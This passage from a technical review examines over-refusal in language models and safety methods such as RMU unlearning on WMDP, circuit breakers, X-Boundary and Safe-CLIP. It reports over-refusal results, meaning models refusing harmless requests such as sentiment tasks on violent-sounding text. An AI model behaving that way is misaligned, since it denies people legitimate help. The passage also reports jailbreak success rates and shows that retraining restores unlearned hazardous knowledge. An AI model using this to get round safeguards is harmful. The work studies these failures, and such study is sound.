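where h_i is the example's representation, h̄ is the average representation of over-refused prompts and T controls how unequal the weights are. Harmful examples that most resemble over-refused prompts therefore count least. MOSR also inserts the beginning of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, so that the model learns to refuse with more context. The table compares it with DPO and with RepBlend, an earlier defence that also changes representations. All figures are percentages.

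| Model | Version | Successful attacks | Over-refusal | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 18.0 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| | DPO | 5.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 |
| | RepBlend | 4.4 | 81.8 | 57.3 |
| | MOSR | 8.2 | 26.3 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 46.5 | 19.9 | 59.1 |
| | DPO | 20.4 | 17.6 | 58.9 |
| | RepBlend | 1.8 | 79.5 | 59.1 |
| | MOSR | 8.3 | 28.8 | 58.7 |

On Llama, MOSR reduced both successful attacks and over-refusal. On Mistral, it made the model much safer but raised over-refusal by nine percentage points. MOSR also left over-refused prompts closer to harmless ones than similar training without its additions did. That could reflect a better representation of harm or a weaker tendency to refuse.

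### Does over-refusal have a direction of its own?

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied a different mistake, which is refusing to do a harmless task on harmful text. In one prompt, the task is to identify the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", which a model can do without helping anyone to kill. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they computed an over-refusal direction the same way as the usual refusal direction, but with over-refused prompts in place of harmful ones. The cosine between the two directions was 0.41 at one middle layer, so they overlapped only partly.

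In the middle layers, prompts grouped mainly by task. Over-refused translation requests lay near answered translation requests, not near harmful prompts. This differs from the overlap found in the MOSR study, perhaps because each task used a fixed instruction that made it easy to recognise. The grouping also fits poorly with the idea that over-refused prompts have merged with harmful ones. A probe separated the two almost perfectly, but Maskey and colleagues caution that they came from different datasets and differed in wording.

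They then extended the study to 12 tasks and two more models. For each model, they measured how much of the variation in the tasks' refusal directions a single direction could capture.

| Model | Refusals of harmful prompts | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Llama was the only model in which over-refusal clearly depended on the task. Even in Llama, five of the six tasks with the most over-refusals supplied only 11 to 18 examples each. Directions averaged over so few prompts are noisy, and noise alone would make them look less alike.

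Steering the model by removing its general refusal direction cut over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but also cut refusals of harmful prompts from 65% to 20%. Using a separate correction for each task eliminated over-refusal and left refusals of harmful prompts at 30%. This method was more precise, but it still removed more than half of the model's original refusals of harmful prompts.

### Similar before safety training began

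Safety training may not have to merge anything for a refusal to spread from one question to the other. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced the spread to similarities that a model already has after pretraining. A small training step on prompt x changes the word scores for another prompt x' roughly in proportion to

K(x', x) = J(x') J(x)ᵀ,

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the scores for prompt x with respect to the model's weights. If the two killing questions depend on the weights in similar ways, teaching the model to refuse one also pushes it to refuse the other.

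Lu and colleagues estimated the size of K, which measures how learning transfers between prompts, for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless ones that sound harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The size of K between the first two groups was high from the start of safety training and stayed roughly constant. One would expect it to rise if training were merging the groups. This evidence is indirect because K does not measure how far apart the prompts' hidden states are.

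Their method, DCR, adds a short stage before safety training. It uses a contrastive loss at a middle layer to push the states of XSTest's 250 safe prompts away from those of 500 harmful prompts. Ordinary SFT follows, with 20,000 normal instructions and 1,000 refusals. In a second comparison, the researchers skipped the contrastive stage and added the safe XSTest prompts to the SFT data. The table gives percentages on OR-Bench because XSTest's safe prompts were in the training data.

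| Model | Training | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe replies to harmful prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 72 | 72 | 59 |
| | SFT with XSTest prompts | 69 | 77 | 59 |
| | DCR, then SFT | 83 | 81 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 34 | 95 | 71 |
| | SFT with XSTest prompts | 53 | 95 | 72 |
| | DCR, then SFT | 71 | 94 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 59 | 93 | 61 |
| | SFT with XSTest prompts | 59 | 91 | 60 |
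| | DCR, then SFT | 85 | 91 | 59 |

DCR reduced over-refusal in all three models with little loss of safety. Adding the same borderline prompts to SFT helped only Qwen2.5-7B, so a shortage of such examples can't fully explain over-refusal. General ability fell slightly on MMLU and more on some other tests. Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, dropped from 45% to 39%.

The theory behind DCR is weaker than its results. Lu and colleagues try to prove that pushing hidden states apart must reduce K, but one step treats the product of two vectors' lengths as no larger than their inner product, which reverses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The support for the mechanism is therefore the empirical finding that K between the two groups fell after the contrastive stage.

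DCR could also cause the collapse that over-refusal is supposed to indicate. Its loss pulls together the representations of prompts in the same group, and all harmful prompts form one group. It therefore favours making prompts about burglary and forgery more alike while separating both from harmless questions. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the models could still tell kinds of harm apart.

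### Harmless cues that set off refusals

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the source of over-refusal in the training prompts. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as asking for help and making a video. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the harmless parts can come to trigger refusals too. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training prompt. They then took a Llama-3-8B model whose safety training others had largely undone and trained it on the original harmful prompts and some ordinary instructions.

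The model refused 4% of the stripped prompts before training and 71% afterwards. Rewording the prompts without changing their content made almost no difference, but refusals fell to 64% when GPT-4o could drop one element and to 45% when it could drop several. Refusals therefore seem to depend on what a request describes as well as on particular words.

Xue and colleagues also compared the model's hidden states for ordinary questions with those for the stripped prompts. The states for questions it refused were closer to those for the stripped prompts than the states for questions it answered. They take this as evidence that the triggers cause the refusals. But they measured the states at the last token, where the states may be similar simply because the model is about to refuse.

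To fix this, they trained on 248 stripped prompts with helpful answers instead of about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The Llama model then refused 59% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, compared with 99.9% after training with Alpaca. It also complied with more of the harmful prompts in another test, 8% compared with 1%. The choice of borderline examples thus seems to matter more than their number.

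The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the Alpaca version was unusually bad. It refused 96% of school maths problems, compared with 1% for the matched version. Lu and colleagues also combined Alpaca with refusals, but their Llama-3-8B refused only 41% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. Xue and colleagues counted refusals of maths problems but not correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about general ability.

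The form of the refusal also affects which cues a model learns. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim) compared stock refusals with explanations and varied where the refusal sentence appeared. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when the sentence opened each training refusal, and 60% when it came at the end. The researchers also removed words from prompts to see which ones most affected the model's uncertainty about the first word of its response. After training with refusal sentences, the most influential words were risky ones in 61% of 79 XSTest prompts and meaningless ones in another 30%. After training on explanations alone, the most influential words were meaningful parts of the request in 99% of prompts.

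The evidence that the model relies on a single word is weaker for "kill" itself. When only training prompts containing "kill" received a refusal sentence, the model answered 76% of harmless "kill" questions, down from 82%, a difference of three questions out of 50. The share of harmless money questions it answered fell further, from 60% to 42%, even though training prompts about money received a refusal sentence only if they also contained "kill".

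### A blank image can move the threshold

Models that accept images let researchers change the context of a request without changing its words. Tests such as *DUAL-Bench* (2025) vary what the image shows, such as a written request for a cake recipe or for bomb-making instructions. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues instead attached the same blank image to every request. The table gives percentages without and with the image. The 100 borderline and 100 harmful requests came from OR-Bench.

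| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

Three of the four models became much more cautious about borderline requests, while two of those three treated neutral ones as before. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call this a threshold shift. A standard measure from signal detection theory offers a rough check:

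d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here H is the share of harmful requests that fail, F is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Moving only the threshold changes H and F but not d′, which falls if the model gets worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When the image is attached, d′ falls from 2.7 to 2.4 for GPT-4o mini and from 2.5 to 2.1 for Flash-Lite. These drops are small for samples of 100, so the threshold explains most of the change.

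The shift doesn't look like a sensible response to risk. Flash-Lite refused 22 percentage points more borderline requests with a black image than with a white one. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to ignore the image only reduced its refusals from 64% to 52%. Among open models, Qwen3-VL-8B refused about 30 points more borderline requests with the image, while three others showed no clear increase. One of those three, Pixtral-12B, became less safe, as the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 48% to 81%.

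### Unused more often than lost

The strongest evidence that a model can over-refuse while still distinguishing harmful from harmless requests comes from an experiment without any training. Kim and Kim gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B five example exchanges in its prompt, two of them about safety. The model answered 52% of XSTest's safe prompts when the two safety examples contained a refusal sentence and an explanation, and 81% when they contained only the explanation. The weights were the same in both cases, so the refusal sentence can't have erased anything from them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered most borderline requests once the blank image was removed, which supports the same conclusion.

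Lu and colleagues report some evidence that safe and unsafe prompts are hard to tell apart in a model's hidden states. They sorted the hidden states for XSTest's prompts into two clusters without using the safety labels, and the clusters matched the labels at most 76% of the time. But clustering picks out the largest differences, which may be in topic or sentence form, so a probe trained on the labels could do much better.

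The evidence therefore favours the view that models fail to use the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, partly because of shortcuts and badly placed thresholds. A weak distinction may still make this failure more likely. Changing a model's representations reduced over-refusal in both DCR and VCL, but neither result shows that safety training had weakened those representations. To settle this, researchers could train probes on matched pairs such as the two killing questions, before and after safety training, and test them on new prompts that the model wrongly refuses.

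### How recent models score

Over-refusal is much rarer in recent models than in those of 2024, though the improvement is uneven. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still responds safely to most harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also over-refuses more. Claude Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says it still helps with legitimate security work.

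A false refusal can also come from outside the model. Separate classifiers screen requests to Claude Fable 5 and pass some of them to an Opus model instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* reports that this happens to roughly 5% of a user's ordinary queries. If a classifier diverts the question about the Python process, Fable's own representations are not the cause.

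## Pushing hazardous text toward one random activation

Training on stock refusals targets a model's words, and any effect on its hidden states is indirect. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) instead trains the hidden states toward a single vector. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a method of unlearning, or removing knowledge that a model has already learned. A model without dangerous knowledge couldn't reveal it even if a user got past its refusals. RMU is now old, but researchers still compare new methods with it.

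The same paper introduced WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. They cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

### What the two losses do to distances

RMU works at one layer. Let h(t) be the original model's hidden state for token t at that layer, and h'(t) the state in the model being trained. Hazardous passages receive one loss and general Wikipedia text the other:

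forget loss = average of ‖h'(t) − c u‖² over hazardous tokens,

retain loss = average of ‖h'(t) − h(t)‖² over ordinary tokens.

Here u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the length of the target. Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss.

The forget loss is the fixed-embedding loss from the toy case, so it shrinks the gaps between the states of hazardous tokens in every direction. If the loss reached zero, every token of every hazardous passage would have the same state at that layer. The retain loss preserves the gaps between ordinary states. If two of these states each move by at most δ, the distance between them changes by at most 2δ.

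Neither loss directly covers an introductory text on viruses. If both applied to it equally and its states could move freely, the combined loss for each state would be lowest at (c u + αh) / (1 + α), so the gaps between states would be multiplied by α / (1 + α). With the α of 1,200 that Li and colleagues used for one model, the gaps would shrink by less than 0.1%. But protecting such text can also protect the hazardous knowledge that overlaps with it. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on biology and computing to use as retained text, but RMU worked better when the retained text was unlike the hazardous text.

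RMU may work by lengthening activation vectors rather than by merging states. Li and colleagues attribute its effect to the greater length because random directions worked as well as the chosen one in an earlier version. Differences between very long vectors can remain but become hard to detect, since transformers usually rescale each vector before processing it. For example, the states (300, 2) and (300, −2) are 4 apart, but only about 0.013 apart once both are rescaled to length 1.

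The target's direction can still have side effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one associated with truthfulness, and the model became more truthful as it unlearned. The shared target therefore still affects later layers.

### A small average loss and large local ones

Li and colleagues applied RMU to biosecurity and cybersecurity in three models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

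| Questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU overall | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
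| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The last four rows are subjects within MMLU. Overall scores fell by only one or two points, but two of the three models ended up at about chance in virology. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's web announcement of the research, described MMLU accuracy under RMU's predecessor as "nearly untouched". The overall score can hardly reflect losses in a few small subjects, because only 166 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions concern virology and 100 concern computer security. Yi-34B gave about 96 fewer correct answers in those two subjects, which lowers its overall score by only 0.7 points.

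The capabilities a model lost depended more on the subject it was made to unlearn than on how dangerous the knowledge was. Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry, and Zephyr's score on hazardous chemistry questions stayed at 45.8%. When they made Zephyr unlearn international and professional law instead, its jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, while its overall MMLU score fell by about four points.

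Still, RMU was more precise than three earlier methods, none of which used a shared vector. Those methods lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 7 to 17 points and removed less of the hazardous knowledge.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov et al., 2025) measured the damage in more detail, using about 353,000 questions on Wikipedia topics at varying distances from the biosecurity questions in WMDP. It tested eight unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All eight reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target and less on more distant ones. Some of this loss is hard to avoid, because a model can reconstruct hazardous knowledge from harmless pieces.

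Performance fell far more on the WMDP questions than on even their closest neighbours. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular phrasings rather than concepts. Another possible explanation for RMU is that it targeted the specific facts the questions test. It never trains on the questions, but its biology texts include the papers that experts used to write them.

The pattern is weaker for cybersecurity. *SHRED* (2026) searched the hazardous texts for keywords from each correct WMDP answer. It found matches for 92.9% of the biosecurity questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many matches were coincidental. A method that lowers the cybersecurity score to near chance must therefore suppress much that its training texts don't contain. This broader suppression could explain the damage to knowledge of ordinary computer security.

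Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found more failures by generating harmless questions designed to expose lost knowledge. Unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to as many as 98.7% of those questions, all of which the original model could answer. That is the worst result from a targeted search, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would notice such failures.

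The size of the local losses also depends on the model and the training settings. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting model answered 81 of 166 virology questions correctly, while versions that other methods had barely changed answered 88 to 90. The gap was much larger in computer security, where the RMU model answered 58 of 100 questions correctly and the other versions answered 79 to 82. With their settings, RMU had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B, while Zephyr's MMLU score fell by nine points instead of one.

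Ataee and Triantafillou also estimated how much RMU had changed the sensitivity of Llama's loss to each weight. The change was almost as large for neighbouring text (6.0%) as for hazardous text (7.1%), but only 0.2% for general text.

### Erased or out of reach

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on RMU models to pick the right answer to WMDP questions. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance, which looks like erasure in the terms of the earlier table.

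But probes read hidden states, while a model stores much of its knowledge in its weights. RMU changes the weights of only three layers. Later layers may still hold the facts but no longer receive a usable version of the question, in which case the answer would never appear in the hidden states. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

A model's score can fall without any change to its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirected Zephyr's hidden states while the model ran, which lowered its WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than a point.

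Retraining gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues found that further training on the cybersecurity texts restored a model's score, but those texts contained the missing knowledge, so the model could have learned some of it again. Ataee and Triantafillou gave Llama-3.1-8B a limited amount of retraining after RMU and also tested it on the neighbouring subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

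| Questions | Original | After RMU | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 69.8 | 32.9 | 69.4 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.2 | 25.9 | 44.1 |
| Neighbouring biology | 77.5 | 60.0 | 77.5 |
| Neighbouring computer security | 75.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Rest of MMLU | 65.7 | 64.7 | 64.6 |

The two neighbouring rows come from small samples, and the fuller virology and biology tests showed a smaller loss. Even so, the scores returned almost exactly to their starting points, which suggests that the model recovered old knowledge more than it learned new material. Models badly damaged by cruder unlearning methods learned almost nothing from the same retraining, but the damage may have made them poor at learning in general. A better comparison would be an undamaged model that had never seen the hazardous material.

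*DETER* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It filtered documents about the target subject out of some models' training data, and for others it combined this filtering with suppression of the subject throughout pretraining. At every model size, adding suppression more than doubled resistance to later retraining compared with filtering alone or RMU. It did limited damage to other abilities.

Unlearning applied after pretraining may reduce general capabilities more when it is designed to last. *SAUL* (2026) tuned several unlearning methods until each brought Zephyr's WMDP score close to chance. One method designed to resist relearning left the model with 41.4% on MMLU, compared with about 54% for the others. The methods also differ in other ways, so resistance to relearning may not explain the whole gap.

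### Circuit breakers have no shared target

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model to break off when it starts to produce harmful text. Like RMU, their method holds the states of ordinary text near their old values. For harmful text, it uses the loss

max(0, cos(h', h)).

This loss reaches zero once each new state is at a right angle to its own original. Suppose burglary starts at (1, 0, 0, 0) and forgery at (0, 1, 0, 0). Training could move them to (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which are just as far apart, or it could move both to (0, 0, 1, 0). The loss would be zero in either case, so circuit breakers allow harmful states to merge but don't require it.

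Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's fixed target in their setup, but training failed to converge. Drawing a new random target at each step worked if all its entries were positive, but not if they averaged zero. The targets that worked still had much in common, since long vectors with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with one another. The result is therefore weaker evidence against a shared target than it seems.

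Across a range of attacks, circuit breakers cut the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model. Average scores on six general benchmarks fell by half a point on Llama and not at all on Mistral. But such averages can miss local losses, as MMLU did with RMU. Of the eight methods that Rinberg and colleagues tested, circuit breakers did the most damage near the target. Local losses therefore don't depend on pushing every hazardous input toward the same vector.

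### Moving borderline requests out of the way

Circuit breakers can also increase over-refusal. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to an imprecise boundary between harmful and harmless hidden states. In its plots, the states for some harmless exchanges on sensitive subjects, such as the health effects of methamphetamine, overlapped with those for harmful exchanges, so altering the harmful states also disturbed the harmless ones.

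X-Boundary keeps the two circuit-breaker losses, erasure and retain, and adds a separation loss. The new loss pushes the model's states for refusals to harmful requests toward a right angle with its states for borderline harmless exchanges. It uses refusals because Lu and colleagues expect most harmful states to end up near them. All three losses apply throughout training, but weight shifts from separation and erasure to the retain loss.

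The table compares X-Boundary with fine-tuning on refusals and with circuit breakers. The attack, ActorAttack, spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The other columns give the percentage of harmless prompts refused on four over-refusal tests.

| Model | Training | Successful attacks | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 58.5 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
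| | SFT | 19.5 | 27.2 | 42.3 | 22.0 | 57.3 |
| | Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| | X-Boundary | 16.5 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 76.0 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| | SFT | 21.0 | 46.0 | 57.7 | 29.3 | 53.7 |
| | Circuit breakers | 15.5 | 20.6 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
| | X-Boundary | 17.5 | 10.4 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 70.0 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
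| | SFT | 37.5 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 29.3 | 58.7 |
| | Circuit breakers | 15.0 | 45.2 | 32.3 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| | X-Boundary | 16.0 | 19.2 | 23.3 | 10.3 | 26.3 |

X-Boundary stopped about as many attacks as circuit breakers with far less over-refusal, and MMLU scores fell by less than half a point. However, refusals on PHTest at least doubled in all three models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separation loss, because X-Boundary also holds the states of borderline harmless exchanges in place, which alone could reduce over-refusal.

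Like DCR, X-Boundary could make a model's representations of different kinds of harm more alike. With X-Boundary, the risk is that most harmful representations may end up near those of refusals. Lu and colleagues did not measure the distances between the representations of different kinds of harm.

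## Redirecting unsafe images and captions in CLIP

RMU pushes every hazardous passage toward one vector. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) instead trains CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, using a separate harmless target for each unsafe picture or caption. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) later found in *SafeR-CLIP* that this training lowered CLIP's accuracy at recognising ordinary images by 22 percentage points, so separate targets are not enough to protect a model's other abilities.

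### One space for pictures and words

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images. For each picture, training pulls the picture's vector toward that of its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch. If v_i is the picture's vector and the t's are the captions' vectors, the loss is

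−log( exp(cos(v_i, t_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(v_i, t_j)/τ) ).

The temperature τ controls how much the closest rivals count. A second loss does the same with pictures and captions swapped.

A search engine can use this space to find the pictures closest to a query. Researchers can also use it for zero-shot classification, which is sorting images into classes without training on labelled examples. To sort photographs of flowers, a researcher writes one caption per species, such as "a photo of a foxglove", and CLIP assigns each photograph to the species with the closest caption. Accuracy can fall because the pictures' vectors have changed, the captions' vectors have changed, or the vectors of matching pictures and captions are no longer close together.

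Other systems reuse CLIP's encoders. The image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses the text encoder, and LLaVA, a chat model that accepts images, uses the image encoder. Making CLIP safer could therefore make several systems safer at once, but damage to CLIP could also affect those systems.

### What Safe-CLIP pulls and pushes

Poppi and colleagues built a training set called ViSU from photographs with human-written captions. A language model rewrote each caption to include something unsafe, from nudity to theft, and an image generator made an image from the new caption. The set contains 165,000 groups, each with a harmless picture and caption and an unsafe picture and caption. The harmless pair is the fixed target for the unsafe pair.

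Two losses redirect the unsafe items. One is CLIP's own loss with the partners changed. It pulls an unsafe picture toward the harmless caption in its group and pushes it away from the other harmless captions in the batch, and it treats unsafe captions and harmless pictures the same way. The other compares like with like. For an unsafe caption t* and its harmless partner t, it is

−cos( T(t*), T₀(t) ),

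where T is the text encoder in training and T₀ is a frozen copy of the original. Two further losses hold harmless items near their old positions and keep harmless pictures matched with their captions.

If redirection worked perfectly, each unsafe item would land where its harmless partner used to be. The model would no longer distinguish the two, which is the aim. But two unsafe captions would still be as far apart as their harmless partners, whereas a perfect RMU would put them at the same point.

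The training made searches safer. Poppi and colleagues mixed 1,000 real images containing nudity or pornography with 10,000 ordinary ones and searched them with unsafe captions. The top result was one of the unsafe images 57.1% of the time with the original CLIP and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP. A CLIP model whose developers had filtered unsafe content out of its training data did little better than the original, at 55.6%.

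### A gun paired with a cake

Yousaf and colleagues argue that many of ViSU's pairs match badly. In one pair, the unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child, and the harmless one describes a cake on a table next to fruit. Another caption in the dataset, about a child sitting at a table with food, would match much better. When that caption appears in the same batch, Safe-CLIP pushes the gun picture away from it.

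The push is strongest for the best alternatives. Let p_j be the softmax probability that the model gives to harmless caption j as the match for the unsafe picture. Leaving out a constant factor and the rescaling of vectors to length 1, gradient descent moves the picture's vector in the direction

(1 − p_i) t_i − Σ_{j≠i} p_j t_j,

where t_i is the assigned target. Suppose the gun picture has a cosine of 0.5 with the cake caption, 0.6 with the child caption and 0.1 with a caption about an aeroplane, and τ is 0.1. The probabilities are then about 0.27, 0.73 and 0.005. The loss pushes the picture away from the child caption about as hard as it pulls it toward the cake, and barely pushes it away from the aeroplane.

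Redirecting unsafe images requires changing weights that the image encoder also uses for harmless pictures of children, tables and food. The losses that preserve the embeddings of harmless items penalize such side effects, but they are computed only on ViSU's everyday scenes, so they don't directly protect distinctions between species of flower or models of car.

It is unclear how common bad pairs are. Yousaf and colleagues give other examples, including a robbery at a cash register paired with a snowboarder, but no count. Poppi and colleagues had 20 people check 1,000 of ViSU's groups, and the participants judged 82.8% of the caption pairs coherent in meaning, which would make roughly one pair in six a poor match. The push can do harm even when a pair is well matched, because the batch may contain other good alternatives.

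### Three changes to the training

For each unsafe caption, SafeR-CLIP first searches the whole dataset for the harmless caption with the most similar vector in the original CLIP. That caption and its picture become the new targets, replacing the ones ViSU assigned.

It also stops pushing unsafe items away from other harmless ones. If u is the vector of the unsafe picture, t* now stands for the vector of its unsafe caption, and t̂ is the vector of the nearest harmless caption, the new loss is

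log( 1 + exp( cos(u, t*) − cos(u, t̂) ) ).

The loss falls as the picture's embedding moves closer to the harmless caption than to the picture's own unsafe caption. The loss pushes the picture away only from that unsafe caption.

Training starts with pairs whose captions are already similar, then adds harder pairs in the second pass through the data and the hardest in the third.

### Where the accuracy went

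Yousaf and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy on 11 image collections covering general objects, pets, flowers, cars, actions and textures. They retrained Safe-CLIP with the same settings as their own method, and also trained a version of CLIP on only the harmless pairs in ViSU.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Flower species (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| Trained on harmless pairs only | 67.3 | 60.5 |
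| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 43.6 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2 | 52.3 |

Training on harmless pairs alone accounts for about 7 of the 22 points that Safe-CLIP lost. Redirecting unsafe content accounts for the other 15. SafeR-CLIP recovers 8 of those, which leaves it 14 points below the original CLIP.

The flower results are the clearest sign that the damage reaches distinctions unrelated to harm. But the image vectors for two species may still form separate groups, and accuracy might have fallen because the vectors for the captions naming them moved away from those groups. A linear probe trained on the image vectors would test this, but Yousaf and colleagues report only zero-shot accuracy.

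They also added the three changes one at a time. The last two columns show how often an unsafe query returned its assigned harmless partner from a pool of safe and unsafe items.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Unsafe caption finds harmless picture (%) | Unsafe picture finds harmless caption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 14.5 | 23.8 |
| With the single negative | 56.4 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
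| With nearest targets as well | 58.6 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
| With easy pairs first as well | 60.2 | 27.9 | 24.6 |

The single negative accounted for more than half of the recovery in accuracy and all of the improvement for unsafe captions. Replacing the predefined targets recovered only 2.2 of the 15 points, although Yousaf and colleagues, in their abstract, attribute the accuracy loss to forcing unsafe concepts toward single, predefined targets. The exact choice of target also made little difference. Averaging the three nearest captions gave 59.9%, and choosing the nearest with a different text encoder gave 59.0%. All these results come from training with one random seed, so gaps of a point or two could be due to chance.

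The gain from using a single negative has two possible explanations. Yousaf and colleagues attribute it to the loss no longer pushing away good alternatives. But the new loss also leaves out the temperature, τ. Safe-CLIP's loss divides by τ, which multiplies the gradient by 1/τ, or about 14 at CLIP's usual starting value of 0.07. The new loss therefore produces much smaller gradients, and SafeR-CLIP's weights did stay closer to the original CLIP's than Safe-CLIP's did. Running Safe-CLIP with a smaller weight on its redirection loss would show how much of the gain comes from smaller gradients alone.

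The accuracy of SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind, similarly fell from 83.8% to 71.3% with Safe-CLIP's training and to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP's.

Because ViSU's bad pairs also make its test scores hard to interpret, Yousaf and colleagues built NSFWCaps, a test set of 1,000 groups whose safe and unsafe versions match more closely. In one group, the safe picture shows a vase of white flowers on a table, and the unsafe version adds a handgun beside it. Given an unsafe caption, the original CLIP retrieved the matching harmless picture 3.8% of the time, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP and 79.5% for SafeR-CLIP. The test suits SafeR-CLIP because it is trained to match unsafe items to the closest harmless ones, which are nearly always the correct answers here. Still, a close harmless match probably serves a user who searches for something unsafe better than an unrelated one.

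### Do nearest targets count as many-to-many?

Nearest targets can be less varied than fixed ones. Captions about a gun beside a child and a knife beside a child might both have a caption about a child with food as their nearest harmless neighbour, and training would then pull them together. Yousaf and colleagues don't report how many unsafe captions share a target. Sharing could be common, because searches among vectors with hundreds of dimensions often return the same few items for many queries.

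The targets are still many-to-many in the sense used here, because they depend on what each input contains. Safe-CLIP might map the gun to a cake and the knife to a snowboarder, which would keep the two far apart for reasons unrelated to guns or knives. Labunets's varied refusal openings had the same weakness, since they differed from one another but didn't match the questions. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points when SafeR-CLIP replaced fixed partners with the nearest ones, which is weak evidence that how well a target fits its input matters more than whether the target is unique.

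A direct test would check whether the model can still match each unsafe caption with its own unsafe picture. That test exists for Safe-CLIP but not for SafeR-CLIP.

### Keeping unsafe content in a region of its own

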